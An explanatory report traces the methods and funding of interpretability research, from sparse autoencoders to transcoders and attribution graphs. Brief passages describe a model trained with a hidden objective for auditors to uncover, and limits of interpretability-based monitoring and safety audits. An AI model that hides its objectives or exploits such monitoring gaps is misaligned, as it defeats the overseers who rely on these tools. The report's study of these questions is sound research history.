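*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) moved from artificial data to real language models. It studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two of EleutherAI's open models, and trained autoencoders mainly on the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics card.

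To judge thousands of features, they used an automatic test from OpenAI. GPT-4 read texts on which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other texts. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored much higher than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. The scores were also far from perfect. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, with the feature described as the letter "W" near the top and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" at the bottom.

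A second test used the indirect-object task from Redwood's paper. The researchers replaced features in Pythia-410M one by one with their values from a sentence with a different name, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the new sentence. They needed fewer replacements and smaller changes to the activations than when they used directions from a standard statistical method.

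The autoencoders lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the increase in uncertainty from having 25 equally likely next tokens to having 40. The method also worked poorly on MLP layers, where many features never became active.

The acknowledgments are unusually informative. Of the five authors:

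- Logan Riggs had support from the LTFF.
- Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy.
- Hoagy Cunningham took part in MATS, with money from the charity AI Safety Support.
- Lee Sharkey was by then at Apollo Research, which presumably paid Sharkey's salary, mainly from donations.
- Aidan Ewart listed EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and it is unknown who, if anyone, paid for Ewart's time.

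If each author counts equally, documented philanthropy funded 60% of the paper, or 80% with Apollo included. Its funding record is much clearer than that of the grokking paper, whose three independent authors named no funder.

The LTFF's report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) states that the fund had paid Riggs, whom it lists as Logan Smith, $40,000 every six months for two years. That is about $6,700 a month, less than Arthur Conmy's $8,700. The fund also supported Cunningham for the same work, but the report doesn't give the amount.

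Anyone searching the fund's database for this project would probably have missed the grant. The official purpose of Riggs's grant was to create language-model tools "to aid alignment research through feedback and content generation", and the fund used the same wording in January 2022, before Conjecture had published anything on the subject. The surname also makes the grant harder to find, because it is Riggs in the preprint but Smith in Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), the version published at ICLR. Only the acknowledgments and the fund's later commentary connect the money to the result.

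The same commentary reports that Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn their finished research on activation steering into academic publications, so donors paid for at least the last stage of that project.

### Who paid for Pythia

The outside team needed contributions from companies as well as its stipends. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, gave EleutherAI the computing power for the project, and OpenAI donated credits for the automatic test. Without Pythia, the team would also have had to train its own language models, as Conjecture and Anthropic did.

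EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online to build open language models. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, later became Conjecture's chief executive. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, supplied the computing to train EleutherAI's Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Stability AI had raised about $100 million from investors. It also employed some of EleutherAI's key staff until EleutherAI set up its own non-profit in 2023. Nat Friedman, one of Conjecture's investors, sponsored the non-profit along with others.

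Venture capital therefore supported the donor-funded paper through its method, which came from Conjecture, and its models, which came from EleutherAI. Counting only the authors' salaries would miss both contributions.

### Anthropic's paper

On 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the outside team's study, Anthropic published its own, *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail.

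One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model write in Arabic. No single neuron had the same function. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

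The team chose that example because it was easy to analyse, so the broader tests matter more. In one, a person rated a sample of features and neurons. The rater could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron, which scored 0, but the typical feature scored 12 and had a clear and consistent explanation. In another test, Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to guess which tokens it makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

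When the 4,096 features replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from its MLP layer. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading too much into these percentages, because the remaining errors may come from a very large number of rare features.

All 24 authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, so it presumably paid for the whole project. Adam Jermyn, one of the five core contributors, had commented on the toy models paper as an independent researcher a year earlier. Anthropic had also paid its researchers to spend a long time trying to build models without superposition, an approach they gave up when they found that neurons could still respond to several features without it. A researcher on a six-month stipend would find it harder to spend that long on an approach that might fail.

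### Comparing the two papers

Two teams with different funders tested nearly the same method at the same time, so this result offers the best direct comparison of funders among the eight. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a forum post by a member of the outside team, describes many of the differences between the two teams' work.

| | Outside team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
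| Main payers | Donors | Anthropic |
| Language models | Pythia, with 6 and 24 layers | Its own, with 1 layer |
| Parameters, without word tables | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 |
| Data for each autoencoder | About 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Features that never activate | Left alone | Reset during training |
| Main checks | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, indirect-object task | Human ratings, Claude, detailed study of single features |

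Anthropic, the richer team, studied a model with about 1/1,500 as many parameters as Pythia-410M, but used about 800 times as much data to train its autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the features sharper, and a one-layer model let them calculate each feature's effect on the output almost exactly.

Anthropic's main autoencoder took roughly 3,000 times as much computing to train as one of the outside team's 1,024-feature autoencoders, estimated by multiplying weights by data. A well-funded university group could probably have afforded even that. The larger difference was in staff time, since Anthropic could assign many people to check the features and build an interface for browsing them. Automatic checks were expensive too. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000, while the outside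 team's main comparison used 150 features per method.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's toy models paper and write that Conjecture's report motivated their work. Bricken and colleagues describe their approach as similar to Conjecture's and call the research by Cunningham's team independent. They studied a one-layer model, which might be a special case, so they cite that team's results on deeper models as a reason to think their own findings would generalise.

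Zhang and colleagues count both papers among the most meaningful advances in interpretability that year. When they circulated a draft, someone they describe as a senior figure in technical AI safety objected strongly, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because it alone gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

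The evidence supports the senior figure's view on validation. Anthropic showed in detail that particular features were specific, affected the output and differed from neurons, and it got the method to work on an MLP layer, where the outside team had struggled. But the outside team published first and had the only evidence from deeper models. The team relied on a few stipends and some donated computing, and Anthropic, one of the best-funded AI companies, cited the team's result in support of its own.

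### Companies scale the method up

The next step required far more money. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It paid for the work with capital that by then came mostly from technology companies and venture firms. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when Anthropic amplified that feature, Claude brought up the bridge in almost every answer. In June OpenAI reported training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing.

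Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope that summer, a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Making it took more than a fifth as much computing as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Tom Lieberum, the student who had replicated the induction-heads test on borrowed computing, led the work, with Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda as co-authors. Like Pythia a year earlier, Gemma Scope gave outsiders an expensive input that someone else had already paid for.

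The companies also fixed a flaw in the original training method, which penalized the size of every active entry and so made the autoencoder systematically underestimate the strength of features. In a simple example from a reader of Conjecture's report, an autoencoder has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess *g*. The loss, (2 − *g*)² + *g*, is lowest at *g* = 1.5 instead of 2. DeepMind's gated autoencoders separate detecting a feature from estimating its strength. OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept only a fixed number of the largest entries.

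*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, apparently by a member of the outside team, points out that the "Golden Gate Bridge" label fits only the feature's strongest activations, which the post puts at under 10% of the total. It also objects that nobody had shown the method could find a particular feature chosen in advance, or all the features relevant to safety.

Researchers moved to the companies along with the method. Anthropic (2024) counted 17 people on its interpretability team in spring 2024, 10 of whom it had hired in 2023. There were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. By August, Hoagy Cunningham was writing with the team in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Zhang and colleagues believe that Anthropic hired several researchers whose work on sparse autoencoders the LTFF had supported. The fund then became stricter about grants for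 mechanistic interpretability because other employers and funders had become more interested in the field, partly thanks to the fund's grantees.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, recognising harmful requests to a chatbot. The team compared classifiers that used only a few autoencoder features with a probe trained directly on the activations, like the ones the Harvard team used for steering. The probe recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, even in kinds of data that it hadn't seen in training. The autoencoder classifiers did clearly worse on unfamiliar data, and training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

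The team announced that it would give the method lower priority. In December 2025 it went further and argued for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods first, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Redwood Research had reached a similar conclusion about circuits three years earlier.

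The DeepMind results are persuasive partly because the team had good reason to hope for the opposite, having spent more than a year and a great deal of computing on sparse autoencoders. But probes have a natural advantage at recognising harmful requests, since researchers know what they are looking for and can collect labelled examples. The team still considered autoencoders useful for exploring a model without a specific question in mind.

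In 2025, a team at Berkeley and Cornell led by Kenny Peng and Rajiv Movva defended sparse autoencoders, arguing that they are a poor tool for acting on known concepts but a good one for discovering unknown ones. In an example of the second use, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, and one of them relied heavily on sparse autoencoders. But the teams could also search the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the autoencoders added.

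Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the sparse autoencoder work on GPT-4, replied to the pragmatic programme in December 2025 by defending the goal of understanding networks completely. But in its newer work toward that goal, OpenAI trains models whose weights are mostly zero, so that their circuits are simpler from the start. This work therefore supports the goal more than it supports sparse autoencoders.

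### Who paid for the critical tests

Google paid for the best-known negative result on sparse autoencoders, but universities and donors paid for many of the others. In early 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT and Google DeepMind compared probes on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels. They found that adding autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.

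*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), from the University of Bristol, found that autoencoders got similar automatic interpretability scores whether they were trained on normally trained transformers or on ones with random weights, which have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had tried a version of this control in 2023 and reached a more favourable conclusion, because their randomised model mostly produced features for single tokens, and they couldn't make sense of the rest. The two findings are compatible if features score well mainly because they are easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. In that case, a high score is weak evidence that a feature matters to the model.

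In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that begin with "S" may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" encodes the first letter instead. Anyone monitoring the first feature would miss such cases. The work came out of LASR Labs, a donor-funded training programme in London. Bergal and colleagues record that one co-author, Joseph Bloom, had earlier received $50,000 from the LTFF for interpretability research on a different kind of model.

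EleutherAI found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different features. For one large dictionary on a model from Meta, only about 30% of the features matched. Some features do have close matches, such as the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues had presented as universal in 2023 because it had a correlation of 0.91 with a feature in a second model.

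More than one kind of funder paid for the criticism. Most of the tests were cheap, and several used free models or autoencoders, including Google's Gemma Scope. By releasing its autoencoders, Google helped outsiders find the tools' weaknesses as well as use them.

Researchers have continued to work on the method, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) is one of many attempts to fix its weaknesses. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still devoted a large part of their survey to sparse autoencoders and related methods, but they listed many failures, including duplicate features, absorption and instability. They include pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six research directions and don't declare either obsolete. As of late 2026, researchers commonly use sparse autoencoders to explore a model and generate hypotheses. Few still expect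 them to produce a complete and reliable list of what a model represents, which was the hope in 2023.

| Stage | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding: Olshausen and Field | Cornell University | University funds, possibly grants | None | Inferred |
| First use on a transformer: Yun and colleagues | UC Berkeley, Facebook, New York University | University funds, company revenue | Google's BERT, sparse coding | Inferred |
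| Preliminary report: Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Conjecture | Investors | Anthropic's toy models, sparse coding | Documented |
| Landmark paper: Cunningham and colleagues | LTFF, Open Philanthropy, MATS, Apollo Research; CoreWeave for computing | Donors; company funds | Pythia, Conjecture's method, OpenAI's models | Documented for three authors and computing, inferred for Sharkey, unknown for Ewart |
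| Landmark paper: Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic | Investors | Conjecture's method | Inferred |
| Scaling in 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Investors, customers, company revenue | The 2023 papers | Inferred |
| Critical tests | Google DeepMind, universities, EleutherAI, LASR Labs | Company revenue, university funds, donors | Gemma Scope, open models | Inferred |

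## Who paid for attribution graphs?

Anthropic presumably paid for the two 2025 papers that made attribution graphs well known. Much of the method came from two 2024 studies done outside the company and paid for mainly by donors and public research agencies. One of those studies began with a suggestion from an Anthropic researcher and developed it further.

An attribution graph is a map of how a language model arrived at one output. Its nodes are mostly features that are active on a single prompt, and its arrows show how much each node contributed to others. A sparse autoencoder can show that features for "Dallas" and "Texas" are both active, but not whether one caused the other.

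### How to build one

The main obstacle is the MLP layers. A feature is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron responds to its input in a nonlinear way, so it is hard to follow one feature through the layer and out the other side. A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the layer. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reproducing its input, it takes what goes into an MLP layer, *x*, and predicts what comes out. Training minimises

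‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's prediction, *z*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, as *α* does for a sparse autoencoder.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant of this loss and build a graph as follows:

1. Replace all the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
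2. For the chosen prompt, add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the substitute and the real model. Hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the real model produced.
3. Calculate how much each source *s* contributes to each later target *t*. With attention fixed, this is a simple product, *A* = *a*ₛ*w*, where *a*ₛ is the source's activity and *w* is the strength of the connection.
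4. Prune the graph by deleting the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Suppress or amplify features in the real model, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The table shows the third step for an invented graph in which a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

| Target | Source | Calculation | Contribution | Share of target's input |
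|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | "Dallas" feature | 4 × 1 | 4 | 80% |
| "Texas" feature | Error node | Fixed | 1 | 20% |
| "Austin" output | "Texas" feature | 5 × 1.4 | 7 | 70% |
| "Austin" output | "Dallas" feature | 4 × 0.75 | 3 | 30% |

Pruning depends on a node's influence along all paths. "Dallas" supplies 30% of the input to "Austin" directly and another 56% through "Texas" (80% of 70%), or 86% in total. The remaining 14% comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of a real graph in which 61% of the influence traces back to the words of the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure for the same prompt was 37%.

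Real graphs are far larger and can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explanation. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

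The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Dallas also connected directly to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

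The most convincing test used a second prompt, about Oakland, to find the features for California. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would not give that answer. The swap also worked with some places that aren't US states, though the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

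The arithmetic results were less clear. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would give. Haiku seems to combine several rough algorithms, unlike the small networks in the grokking research, which learned an exact algorithm for their one task.

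Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The estimate is informal, and they built the method and chose the prompts themselves. They also stress that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### How faithful are the graphs?

A graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same answer as the real model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in several ways on a small research model with 18 layers. Without error nodes, the substitute built with their largest transcoder predicted the same next word as the original in half of the test cases. The test excluded predictions in which the model was at least 80% confident, which made it fairly hard. When the researchers switched off individual features, the effects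 on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs.

One layer after an intervention, the substitute and the real model changed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, but errors compounded over many layers, especially in the size of the changes. The interventions also don't test every arrow in the graph independently. The researchers hold part of the network fixed while they intervene, so some effects agree with the graph by construction, and changes in the model's actual output are better evidence.

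The largest gap is in how the method handles attention. It takes attention patterns as given, so it can show which information moved between words but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the new one. It leaves out the matching step that makes an induction head work, which Anthropic's researchers had explained in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could be seen as a regression. The method also failed on a garbled request for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

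Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit based on these graphs could easily miss the computation that matters. Barez and colleagues also write that it is unclear whether interpretability's current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses. Anthropic's own researchers documented most of these weaknesses, so the company paid for much of the research that criticizes its method.

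### What Anthropic spent

Both 2025 papers list the same 27 authors, all affiliated with Anthropic, and mark eight of them as core or lead contributors. The acknowledgments in "Circuit Tracing" mention no outside funder, and they credit Anthropic's training teams with building both models and its systems team with supporting the computing cluster. As with the induction-heads papers, this documents who provided the computing, but we have to infer who paid the salaries. By 2025 Anthropic's money came mainly from technology companies, venture firms and customers.

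Two of the authors, Hoagy Cunningham and Adam Jermyn, had done earlier interpretability research outside the company.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give estimates of computing time for Google's open Gemma 2 models instead of their own:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Time on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
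| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 hours |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 hours |

At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the two Gemma runs would cost about $630 and $11,500. The Haiku transcoder had six times as many features as the one for the larger Gemma model and used more than five times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same number of layers and the same width as that model, its run would have needed 32 times as much computing, which is about 120,000 hours and $370,000. Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's size, so this estimate could be wrong by a large factor. It also leaves out all the smaller and failed runs.

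At the first section's invented rate of $30,000 a month per person, eight core contributors would cost $240,000 a month, so the final training run might have cost less than two months of their pay. A university could have afforded a transcoder for a small open model, but it couldn't have bought access to the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Who paid for transcoders

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, published in June 2024, was the main precursor to attribution graphs. Others, including an Anthropic team, had proposed transcoders in passing, but this paper was the first to explore them in detail. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who wrote it, thank Joshua Batson of Anthropic for the conversation that led them to try. Batson was later the corresponding author of both 2025 papers.

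They trained transcoders for GPT-2 small and for two of EleutherAI's Pythia models. In a blind comparison on one of the Pythia models, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. That difference is too small to matter, but the result suggested that transcoder features are no harder to interpret.

Their main contribution was the product in the third step above. They showed that one feature's effect on another is the source feature's activity on the prompt multiplied by a connection strength that is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues write that their own graphs use essentially the same core logic.

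To see how much the connections reveal, Dunefsky and colleagues picked features at random in GPT-2 small and tried to work out what they did without reading any text that activated them. One feature was connected to others for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons inside academic citations, then looked at the text and found they were right.

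The funding statement covers two of the three authors, Jacob Dunefsky of Yale and Philippe Chlenski of Columbia. The charity AI Safety Support paid both. Dunefsky also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and Chlenski had a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Yale provided the computing. AI Safety Support had earlier paid for Cunningham's place at MATS, so its payments to Dunefsky and Chlenski may also have been for MATS stipends, but the statement doesn't confirm this or name the charity's donors.

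Neel Nanda lists no affiliation or funder. Google presumably paid Nanda's salary by then, whether or not this project was part of the job.

### Sparse feature circuits and the Northeastern grants

Three months earlier, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had used sparse autoencoders to graph the causal links between features in Pythia-70M. Their method estimates how much the output would change if a feature took a different value, and keeps the features with the largest effects. Their graphs included error nodes, as Anthropic's later did. But each graph usually averaged over many examples of a task, while an attribution graph covers one prompt.

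Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on tests of subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to explain half. However, some of those nodes were error nodes, and removing the ones in the residual stream, the model's running total, badly disrupted its performance.

The researchers also used a circuit to repair a biased classifier, a more practical result than most circuit research had produced. They had trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. A person read the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Switching those off raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93.1%.

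Every author has a named funder:

- Samuel Marks had a grant from Open Philanthropy.
- David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov shared another Open Philanthropy grant. Belinkov also had support from the Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli Foundation.
- Can Rager, an independent researcher, had money from Manifund, a platform on which donors give people budgets to pass on as grants.
- Eric Michaud had a National Science Foundation fellowship.
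- Aaron Mueller had a Zuckerman postdoctoral fellowship.

If each author counts equally and Belinkov's share is split evenly among his three funding sources, philanthropy paid for 78% of the paper and public research agencies for 22%. These figures exclude the regular salaries that Northeastern University and the Technion presumably paid Bau and Belinkov. The donors who had helped fund the Center for AI Safety, whose paper Belinkov had criticised, were also paying for Belinkov's research.

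Open Philanthropy's records show a series of grants to Bau's group at Northeastern:

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Part of $14,459,002 | AI alignment projects, with Bau among 24 named recipients |
| November 2022 | $562,128 over two years | Bau's research on interpreting language models |
| September 2023 | $116,072, later listed as $72,062 | A postdoctoral position for Marks |
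| 2024 | $1,095,017 over two years | Bau's research on interpreting language models |

The match between grant and paper is closest for Marks. Open Philanthropy's record for *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists Marks, Bau's lab and the subject, and the award came six months before the paper. Even the lower amount could plausibly have paid a postdoctoral researcher for those six months. The paper isn't in the record, but the record and the acknowledgment together leave little doubt that the grant supported Marks's work on it.

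Good Ventures' *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* gives the lower amount and dates the change to September 2025. Neither funder gives a reason for the $44,010 (38%) reduction. Marks later moved to Anthropic, so some of the money may have gone unspent. Anyone adding up philanthropic funding from an old copy of the database would overstate this grant by more than half.

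The grant that Bau and Belinkov shared is harder to identify. The two-year grant from November 2022 covers the right period, but its listing mentions only Bau. The phrase "alignment grant" in the acknowledgment fits the earlier round better. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* doesn't break that round down by recipient, so Bau's share is unknown. The $1.1 million grant probably came too late to pay for much of the paper. Open Philanthropy clearly supported the work, but the paper's cost can't be worked out from the total grants to the lab.

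### The open tool and the site that hosts the graphs

Two months after its papers on attribution graphs, Anthropic released a free tool for making the graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the tool to two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, working with Decode Research. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey mentored them. Anthropic pays for the programme, so it presumably paid the two fellows.

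Hanna had already co-written the study of how GPT-2 small compares years, a circuit that Dunefsky and colleagues re-examined with transcoders.

*circuit-tracer* calculates an attribution graph, displays it and lets users test it by changing features. According to its PyPI page, it needs a model whose transcoders are already trained. Training transcoders is the expensive part, so users still depend on whoever trained and released them.

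Users can explore the graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website run by Decode Research. There is little evidence of who pays for it. A list of Nanda's grants on Manifund includes $6,800 for Decode Research's projects, among them SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders. The website may not have received any of that money, and $6,800 would not pay one developer for long, so most of the site's funding must have come from elsewhere.

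The same list includes $11,000 for a project that applied sparse feature circuits and $13,000 in temporary funding for TransformerLens, which had a different name when Redwood's team used it to study GPT-2 small. Nanda helped invent the transcoder method while probably on Google's payroll, and also distributed donors' money to projects on related tools.

### Replications outside Anthropic

Several groups have rebuilt the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features over 12 layers, about a fiftieth of the number of features in Anthropic's largest. Goodfire is a start-up, so its investors presumably paid. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a joint project in which four teams built and compared eleven types of transcoder. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire also made a video course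 on attribution graphs, so competing companies were paying staff to teach the same method.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, has one of the most varied lists of funders in the field. It credits:

- the German research ministry and a German research cluster
- the government of Canada and the province of Ontario
- companies that sponsor the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre
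- Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- a fellowship from the Hector Fellow Academy for one author

Public money and philanthropy are helping give people outside the companies access to the costly step. The list doesn't include amounts, so we can't tell from it which funder mattered most.

Other teams have extended the graphs beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts them to a Gemma model that processes images and text, with a separate transcoder for each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to image generators. Computing a graph on a single processor took an average of 46 minutes for one generator and 23 minutes for another. The researchers tested the graphs by switching off features one at a time in the original models and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The median rank correlations were 0.64 and 0.57,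 so the graphs were informative but far from exact. The funders of both studies are unknown.

### Anthropic's next methods

Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone and expected to replace it. In May 2026 Anthropic was still building on the idea of tracing connections, and had early results on how a feature's links to later features predict whether amplifying that feature will change the model's behaviour. In June Anthropic published work by one of its fellows on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

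In a larger paper that followed on 6 July, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The researchers found these representations with the Jacobian lens, a technique that uses a linear approximation of the model's later layers to translate activations from the middle of the network into words. It lets researchers read some of the concepts the model is using without first training a transcoder, but the resulting list of words doesn't map causes.

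Anthropic also requested an outside review, which is public under the title *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. It is unknown whether the reviewer received a fee. Anthropic presumably paid for the research under review.

| Stage | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits: Marks and colleagues | Open Philanthropy, Manifund, two public agencies, two private foundations or fellowships | Donors, taxpayers | Pythia, sparse autoencoders | Documented |
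| Transcoders: Dunefsky and colleagues | AI Safety Support, LTFF, National Science Foundation; Yale for computing; Google for Nanda | Donors, taxpayers, university funds, company revenue | GPT-2, Pythia, a suggestion from Anthropic | Documented for two authors and computing, inferred for Nanda |
| Landmark papers: Ameisen and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues | Anthropic | Investors and customers | The transcoder method | Documented for computing, inferred for salaries |
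| Open tracing tool | Anthropic, for the two fellows | Investors and customers | Open models and transcoders | Inferred |
| Neuronpedia | Not traced here, apart from $6,800 to Decode Research | Donors, for that sum | Anthropic's method | Unknown |
| Replication by Goodfire | Goodfire | Investors | Anthropic's method | Inferred |
| *CLT-Forge* | German and Canadian public funds, three philanthropic funders, others | Taxpayers, donors, companies | Anthropic's method | Documented |
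| Extensions to images | Unknown | Unknown | Open models, Anthropic's method | Unknown |
| Anthropic's 2026 research | Anthropic | Investors and customers | None identified | Inferred |

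## Does the choice of landmarks hide academic and public funding?

The choice of landmarks hides some academic and public funding. None of the funders traced for the landmark papers on the eight results is a government research agency, but public money supported earlier and later work on several of those results. The mechanistic interpretability community, which grew up around AI companies and donors worried about AI risk, celebrates all eight. University researchers who study language models might have chosen different results, with different funders.

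### Two communities with one subject

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers were publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar as early as 2016. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. In 2018 they started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, which quickly became one of the most popular at natural language processing conferences, and in 2020 the ACL conference gave interpretability its own track. Barez and colleagues cite earlier work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986 and Jeffrey Elman in 1991 on how networks represent concepts and sentences.

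Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in computer vision. Most interpretability research there highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer, and Chris Olah wanted a term to distinguish the study of circuits from that work. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that circuits were new in vision. But when the newcomers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already pursued similar goals with similar methods. Language researchers had trained probes, studied single neurons, interpreted attention patterns and done arithmetic with word vectors. They had also argued about whether finding information in a network's activations shows that the network uses it, a debate the newcomers later repeated. Yonatan Belinkov's objection to the representation engineering paper was one of several such complaints. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started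 their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so many newcomers may not have known about the older work.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also argue that "mechanistic" came to describe who wrote a paper more than how they did the research. Their best example is Neel Nanda's guide, which credited one paper with activation patching and counted that technique as mechanistic, but did not count the same paper's method for editing facts.

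Funding made the label "mechanistic interpretability" attractive. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that effective-altruist charities, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Future of Life Institute, have given millions for this research, but they give no total. They also note that student societies at elite universities discuss the subject over free meals. With students and funders both interested, established language researchers began to use the term for their own work.

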